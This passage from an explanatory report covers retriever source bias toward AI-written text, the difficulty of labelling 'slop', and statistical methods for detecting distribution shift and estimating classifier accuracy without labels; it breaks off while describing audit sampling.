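People can correct for fluent but empty writing once they suspect AI wrote it. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that university admissions staff gave markedly lower ratings to essays they thought were very likely AI-written. Part of that difference may come from real weaknesses in the essays rather than from the suspicion.

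### Source bias: the same meaning in different words

The study of informal and non-native phrasing changed only the style of the answers. The studies of AI-written essays didn't hold the content constant, so they can't separate the effect of style from that of substance. Search experiments can, because researchers have a language model reword human-written passages without changing their meaning. They then put both versions in the same collection and run searches on it. A search model has source bias if it tends to rank the AI versions higher.

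These search models are neural retrievers, which convert the query and each passage into lists of numbers called embeddings. A retriever scores a passage by multiplying its embedding by the query's, entry by entry, and adding up the results. Dai and colleagues reported in 2024 that such retrievers gave higher scores to AI-generated text, and they named the effect.

*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test, with 13 retrievers run on 14 datasets. For each query, the researchers gave the top five results a weight of 1/log₂(1 + i), where i is the result's rank, so that first place counts most. Their measure is the human-written passages' share of the total weight minus the AI-generated passages' share, which ranges from −1 (all AI) to +1 (all human). If human passages take first, third and fifth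 place and AI passages take second and fourth, the result is +0.28.

Five of the retrievers had been trained on relevance labels, which are queries paired with passages that people had marked as relevant. All five tended to rank AI text higher on all 14 datasets, and 61 of these 70 results were statistically significant. The averages were modest, at around −0.1.

The other eight retrievers showed no common pattern. Five were general-purpose embedding models, and one of them, BCE, preferred human text on 12 of the 14 datasets. Three were trained without relevance labels. Of these, SimCSE preferred human text on 13 datasets, while Contriever split evenly. Not all neural retrievers show source bias, therefore, and any explanation of it has to account for the ones that prefer human text.

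### Three explanations

Dai and colleagues suggested that shared architecture causes the bias. Retrievers usually start out as language models, so their structure and early training resemble those of the models that write AI text, which might lead them to score that text higher. This doesn't easily explain the mixed results. SimCSE is built on BERT, as many of the biased retrievers are, yet it scores human text higher almost everywhere. Shared architecture therefore can't be enough to cause the bias, though it may be necessary.

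*Perplexity-Trap* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more specific cause, that retrievers reward predictable text. The standard measure of predictability is perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text. If a language model gives each successive word a probability of one in ten, the text has a perplexity of 10. AI text tends to have low perplexity because language models choose likely words. In the Huang group's data, human passages from a large search dataset averaged 15.0, and AI rewordings of them averaged 11.1.

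To test the idea, Wang and colleagues had a language model reword passages at several temperature settings, which control how random the word choice is. Lower temperatures produced more predictable text (lower perplexity) with almost the same meaning, and the retriever ANCE gave that text higher relevance scores. The correlation between average perplexity and average score was below −0.8 on all three datasets.

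Wang and colleagues also offered a theoretical reason. A retriever built on a language model is trained first to fill in missing words and then to match queries with passages. Under three simplifying assumptions, they proved that the gradients of the two tasks (the directions of change that improve performance) are linked by positive factors. A small edit that makes a relevant passage more predictable would therefore also raise its relevance score. If this is right, retrievers that are better at modelling language should be more accurate but also more biased.

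Their statistical estimates are weaker evidence than the temperature test. Across six retrievers and three datasets, only 10 of the 18 estimates of perplexity's effect on scores were significantly negative. They also assumed that rewording by AI affects the score only through perplexity, which is doubtful because the AI passages in these collections are usually shorter too. When Huang and colleagues lengthened the AI passages, the bias of the label-trained retrievers shrank, often substantially, though most of these retrievers still preferred AI text.

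*Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) more directly challenges the idea that retrievers reward predictable text. It measured perplexity with the retriever's own internal representations and compared each human passage with its AI counterpart. If the idea were right, the more predictable passage of each pair should usually get the higher score. It did so about half the time or less, and only 42% of the time for Contriever on a set of scientific claims. The measure may be noisy, since a retriever's later training can damage its ability to model language, but a strong effect of perplexity should still have shown up.

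The third explanation, from Huang and colleagues, is that the problem comes from the training labels. Passages that people mark as relevant often come from well-edited sources, while the rest of a collection is more mixed. In MS MARCO, a large set of real search queries used to train many retrievers, relevant passages had lower perplexity and slightly rarer vocabulary than the others. AI rewordings also had lower perplexity and rarer vocabulary than the human originals. A retriever that learned to treat edited prose as a sign of relevance would therefore score AI text higher too.

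Retrievers learn by contrast: they see a query, a relevant passage and some irrelevant ones, and adjust until the relevant one scores highest. With unlimited data and flexibility, the best possible score for passage d and query q is

s(q, d) = log [ p₊(d | q) / p₋(d | q) ] + C(q)

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities of drawing the passage as a relevant and as an irrelevant example, and C(q) is the same for every passage. Suppose that, among passages with the same meaning, fluent ones are twice as common in the relevant examples as in the irrelevant ones. The best possible score then includes a bonus of log 2, or 0.69, for fluency alone. This is the same odds multiplier that polish earned in the earlier Bayes calculation, and in training it really does improve the ranking.

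### What retraining the same models showed

To isolate the effect of labels, Huang and colleagues took the three retrievers trained without labels and trained them further on MS MARCO. On MS MARCO's own passages, Contriever's score moved from +0.280 to +0.012, E5's from +0.094 to −0.044, and SimCSE's from +0.384 to −0.053. Contriever ended close to neutral on that dataset, but it favored AI text on 12 of the 14 datasets.

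Huang and colleagues' figures are less uniform than the consistent shift towards AI text they describe. On HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions, Contriever began with a strong preference for AI text (−0.273), and the extra training nearly removed it (−0.004). Training on MS MARCO seems to pull retrievers towards a mild preference for AI text, whether their initial preference for it was stronger or weaker. That still supports the labels explanation, since the models' architecture didn't change.

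Xion and Nejdl ran a separate version of this test with a different measure, the gap in ranking quality between human and AI passages as a percentage of their average. On the scientific claims, Contriever favored human text by 20% before training on MS MARCO and AI text by 26% afterward. After training on NQ320K, a set of questions answered from human-written passages, all four retrievers in the study instead favored human text on that dataset, Contriever by 96%. When Xion and Nejdl replaced the NQ320K training passages with AI rewordings, Contriever favored AI text by 50%.

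So labels can bias a retriever in either direction, depending on the training examples they come with. This fits the general claim that retrievers learn whatever surface traits correlate with relevance in training, but not the narrower claim that relevance labels always reward fluency. Nobody in this literature has explained why MS MARCO and NQ320K differ.

It is also unclear which traits are responsible. Across 57.6 million pairs of queries and passages, Huang and colleagues found that relevance scores correlated only weakly with perplexity (−0.021 to −0.033) and rare vocabulary (0.003 to 0.012). Even the strongest of these correlations accounts for only about 0.1% of the variation in scores. These figures are compatible with the Wang group's −0.8, which compares averages over many rewordings of the same passages, because most of Huang's pairs concern different subjects, and subject matter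 affects scores far more than anything else. But they are not evidence that perplexity or rare vocabulary is the main shortcut.

The embeddings provide better evidence. Huang and colleagues calculated the average shift from a human passage's embedding to that of its AI rewording, and the average shift from an irrelevant passage's embedding to that of a relevant one. On most datasets the two shifts pointed in similar directions, far more so than by chance. Retrievers therefore represent "AI-written" and "relevant" in overlapping ways, though no single measurable trait explains the overlap.

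They tried two remedies based on this account. One replaces the irrelevant examples used in training with passages that people marked as relevant to other queries. The relevant and irrelevant examples are then both well edited, so fluency no longer separates them. Average bias was −0.023 with this method, compared with −0.097 in standard training, which adds irrelevant passages from the wider collection that are hard to tell from relevant ones. Ranking quality fell slightly, from 0.493 to 0.475 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two kinds of irrelevant example also differ in difficulty, so fluency may not explain the whole improvement.

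The other remedy needs no retraining. It subtracts from every passage's embedding the component that lies along the average shift from human to AI text:

v′ = v − ⟨v, n⟩ n

Here v is the embedding, n is a vector of length 1 in the direction of the shift, and ⟨v, n⟩ is the component of v in that direction. The researchers estimated n from 1,100 pairs of passages from other datasets. The correction left between 13% and 68% of the original bias, depending on the retriever, and also worked on text from a newer language model. But it removes only the average shift, and some passages shift the opposite way when AI rewords them.

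Wang and colleagues had earlier proposed subtracting an estimate of perplexity's effect from each score. In the Huang group's comparison, this correction left 65% of the bias, while the group's own method left 51%. The perplexity correction can also overshoot, and on one dataset it turned ANCE's preference for AI text into a larger preference for human text.

Of the three explanations, the one based on labels has the best support and carries over most easily to other classifiers. A quality classifier, like a retriever, learns from examples that people have labeled as better or worse, so it will reward fluency whenever the better examples are more fluent. But both versions of each passage in these experiments have the same meaning, so the experiments measure only how much style raises the score. They don't show how often that increase is large enough to rank an empty text above a good one.

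### Can emptiness be measured?

Empty content here means fluent material that says little that is relevant, specific or true. A classifier could be trained to penalize it directly if people could label it reliably. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty et al., 2025) tested how far people agree about a similar category, "slop". The word popularly refers to low-quality AI content, although the researchers point out that people write it too.

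They asked 19 experts, including writers, journalists, linguists and philosophers, to define slop, and sorted the answers into seven faults under three themes.

- Information utility: low density (few ideas for the length) and irrelevance.
- Information quality: factual errors and bias.
- Style: repetitive or formulaic structure, incoherence, and unsuitable tone.

Three professional copy-editors then read news articles and short answers to search queries, some written by people and some by AI. They decided whether each text was slop and then marked the passages that had any of the seven faults. All three read the same 45 articles and 10 answers so the researchers could measure how much they agreed.

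The editors hardly agreed on the overall verdict. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was between −0.12 and 0.11 for the three pairs of editors. Kappa can be misleadingly low when editors use a label rarely or at very different rates, so the researchers also calculated Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance differently. AC1 was between 0.07 and 0.21.

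The editors agreed much more on some of the separate faults. AC1 was 0.75 for factual errors, 0.73 for bias, 0.55 for density and 0.51 for coherence. It was only 0.24 for relevance, even though irrelevance was the strongest predictor of whether an editor would call a text slop. The improvement also depends on the measure, since kappa for density and factual errors was still only 0.17 and 0.18. The editors tended to highlight the same stretches of text (64% to 80% overlap), even when they gave different reasons.

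The editors gave their overall verdict as a first impression, which may have added to the disagreement, and they agreed more on news than on short answers. Still, a platform that asks reviewers "is this slop?" will probably get labels that depend heavily on the reviewer. Narrower questions should work better, such as whether a post contains a factual error or how much it says for its length. But a post can pass both tests and still be of no use to its readers, and the reviewers are least reliable when judging relevance.

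Automatic methods were poor at detecting slop. Standard text statistics, such as measures of repetition and sentence structure, separated slop from other texts only slightly better than chance. Shaib and colleagues gave three language models, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini, the same guide the editors used. The models classified between 3% and 8% of texts as slop, compared with about 35% for the editors, and detected at most 12% of the texts the editors had labelled as slop. GPT-5 identified less than a fifth of the faulty passages the editors had marked, even with worked examples in its instructions.

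When the researchers asked about one fault at a time, GPT-5's results looked better, but it did no better than random choice at picking out the news articles in which editors had marked something. It marked something in 80% of articles, and the editors had marked something in 81% of those, compared with 82% of all articles.

Much stronger models have appeared since, and they may well do better. But the editors barely agreed with each other about the verdict, so no model could have agreed closely with all of them. A low score against such labels may reflect a weak model, unreliable labels or both, and testing a better model will not show which until people agree on what they are looking for.

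### Why a high score hides the mistake

Reviewers mostly read posts that score low or that users report, so a post that scored 0.99 rarely gets a label. Engineers also often choose new training examples with scores near the threshold, where the classifier is least certain and each label improves it most. This can make labels for high-scoring posts even rarer.

Suppose a network publishes 10,000 posts in a day, and 500 of them are flawless filler that the classifier scores at 0.99. Reviewers label 300 posts that scored between 0.6 and 0.8, plus 100 that users reported. If users report one filler post in a hundred, five of the 400 labeled posts are filler. Even if reviewers label all five correctly, the classifier's five confident mistakes look like ordinary errors and don't show that filler makes up 5% of the day's posts.

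The labels that do come in can make the classifier look accurate. If reviewers find that most demoted posts deserved it, measured precision stays high, because it doesn't depend on the posts the classifier let through. Retraining on those labels improves scores near the threshold, but the highest scores still depend on the original training data, which predates the filler.

On the GRE, a person also reads every essay that e-rater scores. If the machine gives an essay a 5 and the person gives it a 2, the disagreement is visible, whichever score is right. Few platforms could afford to have a person read every post, and without that check, a mistaken classifier score of 0.99 looks the same as a correct one.

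## The case for automatic monitoring without new labels

Having people read posts is slow and expensive. If three reviewers each read 1,000 posts at two minutes per post, one check of the imaginary network's classifier would take 100 hours of work. A large platform runs many classifiers in many languages, and a classifier can fail in Portuguese while it still works in English. With ten classifiers and twenty languages, checking each classifier in each language would take 20,000 hours, and the posts might have changed again by the time the reviewers finished.

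In some fields, spending more money doesn't produce labels any sooner. A hospital that predicts which patients will die within 14 days has to wait 14 days to learn whether it was right, and a lender may wait months to find out who defaults.

A classifier's inputs and scores are available immediately for every item, at almost no cost. Supporters of automatic monitoring therefore want software to monitor them and alert the operator when something looks wrong. The alerts don't have to be right every time to be useful, because an operator who can afford only a few thousand labels a month will get more from those labels if the software identifies which week and language to check.

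Monitoring software can test whether the classifier's inputs or scores have changed, or it can estimate the classifier's current accuracy. Testing for change is simpler. It was the usual practice in industry, according to *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring* (2022), a set of course notes on machine learning in production.

### Testing whether the inputs have changed

A two-sample test compares a reference sample, usually from the training data, with a sample of recent inputs. Suppose the network's engineers measure the lengths of 100 posts from launch and 100 from this week.

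1. They assume provisionally that both samples come from the same distribution.
2. They compute one number for how much the samples differ. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If 30% of the launch posts and 55% of the recent posts are under 100 words, and the gap is no larger at any other length, the result is 0.25.
3. They work out how often chance alone would produce a gap that large. One way is to shuffle the 200 posts, deal them into two new groups of 100, compute the gap again, and repeat this thousands of times.
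4. The share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one is the p-value, here about 0.004. If it is below a chosen limit, often 0.05, the software raises an alarm.

The University of Pennsylvania's *distribution shift* notes describe such tests as addressing the probability that both samples came from the same distribution. This is a common shorthand, but strictly the p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if both samples came from the same distribution.

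Banks often use a simpler measure, the population stability index (PSI), to check that loan applicants still resemble the people in the training data. An analyst sorts the values of a trait into groups and compares each group's share then and now:

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is group i's share in the reference data and qᵢ is its current share. In the running example, polished posts rise from 44% to 90% of the total and unpolished posts fall from 56% to 10%:

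PSI = 0.46 × ln(0.90 / 0.44) + (−0.46) × ln(0.10 / 0.56) = 0.33 + 0.79 = 1.12

*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives the usual cut-offs for the population stability index. A value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one. The index would pass 0.1 when about 60% of posts were polished and 0.25 at about 69%, so a network that tracked polish would get an alert well before the share of polished posts reached 90%.

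The cut-offs are rules of thumb. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, points out that people use them without considering how often they produce false alarms or miss real shifts. The cut-offs also ignore sample size and the number of groups. When nothing has changed, the expected value of the index is roughly (B − 1)(1/N + 1/M), where B is the number of groups and N and M are the sample sizes. With ten groups and 100 posts in each sample, the expected value is 0.18, and chance alone pushes the index above 0.25 in roughly one comparison in five. With 100,000 posts in each sample, an index of 0.05 would be overwhelming evidence of a change, but the cut-offs would still class it as stable.

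The index is also sensitive to small groups. A topic that grows from 0.1% to 3% of posts adds almost 0.1 to the index by itself, and a group that is empty in one sample makes the index infinite. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) provides standard errors for the index, so analysts can replace the fixed cut-offs with a statistical test. It also describes a related measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which can't exceed ln 2 (0.69) however small a group is.

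Both the KS test and the PSI look at one trait at a time. Suppose the shares of polished posts and of detailed posts stay the same, but fewer posts are both polished and detailed. Separate tests on polish and detail would miss this. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect it, because it compares whole posts. The engineers represent each post as a list of numbers and use a function called a kernel to measure how similar two posts are:

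κ(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / σ)

The similarity is 1 for identical posts and approaches 0 as they get further apart, at a rate that depends on σ. The engineers then combine three averages:

MMD² = (similarity of two launch posts) + (similarity of two recent posts) − 2 × (similarity of a launch post and a recent post)

If the two periods have the same distribution, the averages are equal and the result is zero. In a small example where polish is the only trait, two posts have a similarity of 1 if both are polished or both are unpolished, and 0 otherwise. Two launch posts match 51% of the time, two recent posts 82%, and a launch post and a recent post 45%, so MMD² is about 0.42. The engineers can get a p-value by shuffling, as before. The drawback is that the computation grows with the square of the sample size, because the method compares pairs of posts. The 2022 course notes describe MMD as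 popular in research, but their author knew of no company that used it.

Engineers can also run these tests on the classifier's outputs, which reduce a long post to one or a few numbers that depend only on traits the classifier uses. If members start writing about a new phone, a vocabulary test will detect it, but the scores of a classifier that uses only polish won't change. In the running example, though, the share of posts scoring 0.14 falls from 56% at launch to 10% later, a KS gap of 0.46. With 100 posts from each period, chance produces a gap above 0.19 in at most about one comparison in twenty, so the software would raise an alarm.

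### What *Failing Loudly* found

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) published an influential early comparison of these options in *Failing Loudly*. They used two standard collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of photographs of objects. They altered the test images in ten ways, including adding noise, rotating and shifting the images, removing much of one category, and making tiny changes designed to fool the classifier. Then they measured how often each method detected the change at a p-value threshold of 0.05.

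Some methods tested the raw pixels, and others first compressed each image into fewer numbers. Another trained a model, called a domain classifier, to tell old images from new ones. If the classifier does better than chance on images it hasn't seen, the old and new images must differ. These are the shares of changes that three of the methods detected, with the KS test for the pixels and the outputs.

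| New images | Raw pixels | Domain classifier | Classifier's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36% | 21% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 54% | 51% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 72% | 67% | 79% |

Testing the classifier's outputs worked best overall, which was surprising because the theory behind the method assumes label shift, and most of the changes were of other kinds. The method is convenient for operators because they already have the outputs. Running a separate Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each output did about as well as a maximum mean discrepancy test, even with a strict correction for the number of tests.

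With 100 new images, the output tests detected 82% of large changes but only 14% of small ones. When a change affected only a tenth of the images, they detected it only 66% of the time, even with 10,000 images. A wave of AI-generated posts may be similarly hard to detect in its first weeks, when it makes up a small part of the feed.

Some of the alarms were for harmless changes. One test used photographs of objects on a turntable, with one half of the rotation as old data and the other half as new. The software detected the difference, but the classifier stayed as accurate as before. The software also raised an alarm on the original training and test sets of the handwritten digits, which researchers had treated as interchangeable for years. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right. That difference had a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ but no practical effect on the classifier.

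### Windows, repeated tests and false alarms

A monitor's false alarm rate depends partly on which periods it compares. A short window catches a sudden change within hours, but it can also flag an ordinary cycle as a shift. If the reference data cover Monday to Saturday, the first Sunday will look unusual. A reference period of two full weeks avoids this.

Comparing each week with the week before hides slow change. Suppose the share of polished posts rises by one point a week, from 44% to 90%. With samples of 1,000 posts, chance alone typically moves the measured share by about two points from week to week, so no single comparison is likely to stand out. Comparing each week with launch would reveal the trend, but it would also pick up every harmless change since then.

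Running more tests also produces more false alarms. If the monitor tests 50 independent traits every day with a p-value limit of 0.05, it has a 92% chance of at least one false alarm on a day when nothing has changed. Drift-detection software can correct for this. The detectors in DataEval's *Distribution Shift* guide learn from reference data, then test each new batch and return a p-value and a yes-or-no flag. One option is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the limit by the number of traits, here 0.05 / 50 = 0.001. This holds the chance of any false alarm in a batch to 5%. A daily test could still produce about 18 false alarms a year, and the stricter limit makes a real change in a single trait harder to detect.

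With large samples, the problem is that even tiny changes become statistically significant. With a million posts in each sample, a rise in the polished share from 44.0% to 44.2% has a p-value of about 0.004. The 2022 course notes suggest that a difference is probably serious if it shows up in a small sample, and probably not worth worrying about if it takes a huge one to detect.

This rule of thumb concerns the size of a change, which is a poor guide to its harm. An election or a football tournament can change a feed's vocabulary within a day, and a test on the inputs will correctly detect the change in a small sample. But if polish predicts usefulness as well in posts about football as in other posts, the classifier is no less accurate than before. Leest and colleagues cite earlier research in which measures of drift correlated only weakly with losses in performance. An operator who investigates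 several such alarms and finds nothing wrong may stop investigating them. Supporters of automatic monitoring have therefore looked for ways to estimate accuracy directly.

### Estimating accuracy without new labels

The simplest estimate of accuracy is average confidence, which is the probability that the classifier gives to its own answer, averaged over all posts. In the running example, this average is 0.73 for polished posts and 0.86 for unpolished ones, so the estimated accuracy falls from 80% at launch to the 74% calculated earlier (0.90 × 0.73 + 0.10 × 0.86). An operator who tolerates a five-point rise in the error rate would get an alarm on the first day without paying for any labels.

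Importance weighting gives the same figure using the labelled launch posts. It weights each post by its kind's current share of posts divided by that kind's share at launch, so each polished post counts 0.90 / 0.44 = 2.05 times and each unpolished post 0.10 / 0.56 = 0.18 times. Per 1,000 launch posts, the classifier correctly classified 320 polished and 480 unpolished ones, which come to 740 after weighting, or 74%. The method assumes covariate shift, so it works only if a polished post is as likely to be useful now as it was at launch.

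Other estimates assume label shift, in which only the shares of useful and useless posts change. At launch 80% of useful posts and 20% of useless ones were polished. If u is the new share of useful posts, the polished share should be

0.8u + 0.2(1 − u) = 0.9

which gives u = 1.17. Since 117% of posts can't be useful, the software can rule out pure label shift without any labels. It couldn't have done so if the polished share had risen only to 70%, because a useful share of 83% would explain that.

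Inputs and labels can also shift together. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, give the example of a company whose customers become more likely to leave in some states and less likely in others. They assume that the labels and a few traits change, but that items with the same label and the same values of those traits otherwise look as they did before. Their software reweights the old labelled data to resemble the new unlabelled data, then computes accuracy on the reweighted data. On datasets with real shifts, its estimation error was up to 66% lower than that of standard methods.

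### Average thresholded confidence

Average confidence depends directly on calibration, and classifiers tend to lose calibration on unfamiliar data. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which depends less on calibration.

1. Take labelled items from the training period that the classifier did not train on, and measure its error rate, say 20%.
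2. Find the confidence level t that 20% of those items fall below, say 0.62.
3. Count the share of new, unlabelled items that fall below t. This is the estimated error rate. If 31% of this week's posts have a confidence below 0.62, the estimate is 31%.

The number of items below the threshold has to match the number that the classifier gets wrong, but they don't have to be the same items. This method doesn't work for the running example's classifier, which gives only two confidence values. At launch 44% of posts have a confidence of 0.73 and the rest have 0.86, so no threshold leaves 20% of posts below it.

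Garg and colleagues tested several methods on images and text. The table gives the average difference, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy for four of their tests. They had first calibrated the classifiers on data from the training period.

| New data | Average confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| New photographs of the same categories (ImageNet) | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Product reviews (Amazon) | 2.4 | 1.6 |
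| Online comments (CivilComments) | 11.0 | 7.1 |
| Unfamiliar subtypes of familiar living things | 26.1 | 11.4 |

ATC was the better method in all four tests, often by a wide margin. But its errors were larger than a five-point tolerance on unfamiliar subtypes and on online comments, the test closest to content moderation. With errors that large, an operator could easily miss a harmful shift or get a false alarm.

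Their theoretical analysis includes a case much like the problem with polish. Suppose one trait always points to the right label, a shortcut feature usually does, and a classifier uses both. The classifier makes mistakes only when the two conflict. A conflict also pulls its total towards zero, which lowers its confidence. Every item below ATC's threshold contains such a conflict. If the shortcut becomes less reliable, conflicts become more common, and errors and low-confidence items increase in the same proportion, so ATC's estimate stays accurate.

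This is a good theoretical reason to think software can detect a failing shortcut without labels. But the proof requires the classifier to give some weight to the reliable trait, so it doesn't cover the running example, where the classifier uses only polish. The proof also requires the reliable trait to keep its old range of values within each label. If that range shrinks, ATC can overestimate accuracy.

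### Disagreement between models that fit the old data

Monitoring software can also compare the classifier with other models that fit the training data about as well. Suppose one model relies on polish and another on specific detail. Both work at launch because polished posts are usually detailed. If nurses join the network and write about ward staffing, the two traits still occur together, so the models agree and the software raises no alarm. It does raise one when polished posts with little detail arrive, because the models then give opposite answers.

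Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a method called D3M in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*. In its ideal form, D3M searches all models of a given type that do well on the training data for the one that disagrees most with the deployed classifier on the new inputs. It raises an alarm if this disagreement is larger than any it could find on old inputs. A new topic shouldn't trigger an alarm if the training data already settle the right answers for it, because all the models that fit those data will then agree.

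That search is impractical for large networks, so D3M uses random sampling instead.

1. **Train.** Engineers give the classifier a final layer that produces a range of plausible outputs for each input. The deployed classifier's answer comes from their average.
2. **Calibrate.** The software draws a batch of, say, 50 inputs from old data that the classifier did not train on. It samples 5,000 alternative sets of answers for the batch and records the largest share of answers in any set that differ from the deployed classifier's. It repeats this for 1,000 batches to learn the normal range.
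3. **Deploy.** The software makes the same calculation for 50 new inputs. If the result is at or above the 90th percentile of the normal range, it raises an alarm.

D3M doesn't need the training data after calibration, which helps when privacy rules restrict how long a hospital can keep patient records.

For the ideal form with two categories, Nguyen and colleagues prove that the false alarm rate stays close to the chosen limit under harmless shifts, given enough training data. They also prove that detection becomes very likely with enough data if the largest disagreement is higher on new inputs than on old ones. Some harmful shifts don't raise this disagreement, and collecting more inputs doesn't help detect them. A harmful shift is more likely to be of this kind if the classifier was inaccurate to begin with.

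The link between disagreement and real errors also depends on each input having the same correct label as in training. During a flood of polished filler, this holds only if the models receive the full text of each post, not just features such as polish.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three datasets where a shift was known to reduce accuracy. They compared it with a test on the classifier's outputs and with Detectron, an earlier method that trains new models to disagree each time it checks a batch. These are the shares of harmful shifts each method detected.

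| New data | Outputs, 50 inputs | Detectron, 50 inputs | D3M, 50 inputs | D3M, 200 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients at other hospitals | 46% | 82% | 69% | 99% |
| Newly collected photographs | 12% | 83% | 74% | 99% |
| Tissue slides from another hospital | 87% | 96% | 99% | 100% |

Another test used records of more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals to predict deaths within 14 days. A model trained on older records lost little or no accuracy over the following years, and D3M raised few alarms compared with the other methods. When a model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 was applied to groups with more and more patients over 85, its performance clearly fell, and all the methods detected the change.

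These detection rates are probably optimistic. The researchers chose D3M's settings partly by how well they detected the harmful shifts in each experiment, but an operator has no examples of future failures to tune on. They also counted only runs with a false alarm rate below 10% on normal data, although an operator could make that check before deployment. None of the datasets contained AI-generated text, and results with 50 inputs varied a lot between runs. The sampled alternatives differ only in the final layer, so they resemble one another more than the polish and detail models in the example do.

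### Recreating the shift on old data

Importance weighting can go badly wrong when the recorded inputs are inaccurate. Suppose half the network's posts reach the classifier with the author's history blank because two databases no longer match. Importance weighting would treat them as posts by newcomers and give more weight to the labels on posts by genuine newcomers.

Leest and colleagues measured this kind of mistake on data from a music-streaming service, using a model that predicts which customers will cancel. They scored the model by F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. When they simulated customers who really listened less, importance weighting estimated the F1 score to within 0.01 on average. When they set the listening records of a random half of customers to zero, as a failed database join might, the estimate was off by 0.16. Assuming that performance hadn't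 changed would have given an error of only 0.09.

Their method, counterfactual model testing, recreates both kinds of change in old data with known labels. An engineer uses the pipeline's records to identify faults, such as failed joins, stale data or a change of currency. The software then introduces the same faults into the old data at the same rate. It reweights the old data to match the current population, using only traits that the faults haven't affected. Finally, it runs the model on the result and compares the predictions with the known labels.

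The researchers added simulated faults to twelve benchmark datasets and to data on streaming customers, trip times and loans. These were the average errors in the accuracy estimates, in percentage points, when values were missing and the population had also changed.

| Data | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Counterfactual testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve benchmarks | 3.38 | 2.55 | 1.70 |
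| Streaming customers | 13.45 | 4.87 | 2.95 |
| Loans | 6.71 | 1.80 | 1.46 |

Counterfactual testing usually gave the smallest error for other faults and measures too, with a few exceptions. For example, assuming no change gave the smallest error for the F1 score on loans with missing values.

The method can also estimate how much each repair would help. In a twelve-week trial on the streaming data, the researchers introduced five faults, and labels arrived 37 days late. In week 6, a failed join affected a large share of customers, but fixing it would have helped little. Correcting how the system recorded payment types would have helped most. An engineer who prioritized repairs by the size of each change could have fixed the wrong fault first.

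Over the twelve weeks, the estimates were more accurate on average than those from importance weighting, but they missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8. The drop would have happened even without the simulated faults and coincided with a near doubling of the share of customers who cancelled. The researchers did not establish the cause. Reweighting can account for a change in the mix of customers, but if similar customers start to behave differently, the old labels no longer describe them.

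In the main experiments, the researchers assumed that the operator had correctly identified every fault. When they relaxed this assumption, the estimates got worse as the operator missed more faults. All the datasets contained tabular data, so the results are more relevant to the account and activity data that a platform's classifiers use than to the text of posts.

### What each method assumes about the shift

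Garg and colleagues prove that no method of estimating accuracy without new labels works for every kind of distribution shift, so the choice of method depends on which assumptions about the shift are plausible.

| Method | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Tests on inputs (KS, PSI, MMD) | Harmful shifts change the traits that the software measures |
| Tests on outputs | Harmful shifts change the distribution of scores |
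| Average confidence | The scores are still calibrated on new data |
| ATC | The share of items below the threshold still equals the error rate |
| Importance weighting | Each input has the same chance of each label as before, and the old data include similar inputs |
| Label-shift estimates | Items with a given label look as they did before |
| Chen and colleagues' method | Only the labels and a few traits shift, and everything else looks the same once those are fixed |
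| D3M | The right label for each input is unchanged, and harmful shifts increase disagreement between models that fit the old data |
| Counterfactual testing | The operator has identified the pipeline faults, and unaffected traits capture the change in population |

The tests on inputs and outputs rely on the weakest assumptions, but they can't show whether a change is harmful. The other methods address that question under stronger assumptions. All of these methods cost much less than human review, so an operator can run several at once and investigate when their results disagree.

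An alarm can also help reviewers decide where to start. Rabanser and colleagues suggest having people label the items that a domain classifier most confidently identifies as new, then checking how many the deployed classifier gets wrong. In their experiments, this approximated accuracy on the new data well, with between a hundredth and a thousandth as many labels as there were items. The approximation could be much worse elsewhere, because the most unusual items aren't a fair sample of everything the classifier receives. But if the network's reviewers read 50 of its most unusual new posts and found that most were filler with high scores, its engineers would know within a day that they had a problem.

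## The case for labelling a fresh sample continuously

When software picks out 50 unusual posts and reviewers find that most are filler, the reviewers' labels reveal the problem. Some engineers and statisticians conclude that people should label new items continuously, even when no alarm has sounded. They argue that an error is a mismatch between the classifier's answer and the correct one. Inputs and scores don't include the correct answer, so an operator who wants to know the error rate has to keep collecting labels. Garg and colleagues proved that no label-free estimate works for every shift, which supports this argument.

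Facebook's "proactive rate" for hate speech is the share of removed posts that its systems found before any user reported them. The rate was over 97% by 2021, but Facebook (2021) pointed out that it doesn't measure how much hate speech the systems missed. If a platform removes 100 posts and found 97 of them before users reported them, its proactive rate is 97% even if it missed another 1,000. Facebook (2019) had already noted that people sometimes see harmful content more because nobody detected or reported it than because it was removed slowly.

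### Drawing an audit sample

An audit sample is a random sample of current items that people label to measure the classifier's present error rate. The imaginary network could draw one each week.

1. Software picks 400 of the week's posts at random, giving every post the same chance whatever its score.
2. Reviewers label each post useful or useless without seeing the score.
3. Engineers count how often the classifier's answer matches the label.

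If the classifier is right on a share p of n posts, the 95% margin of error is about

±1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

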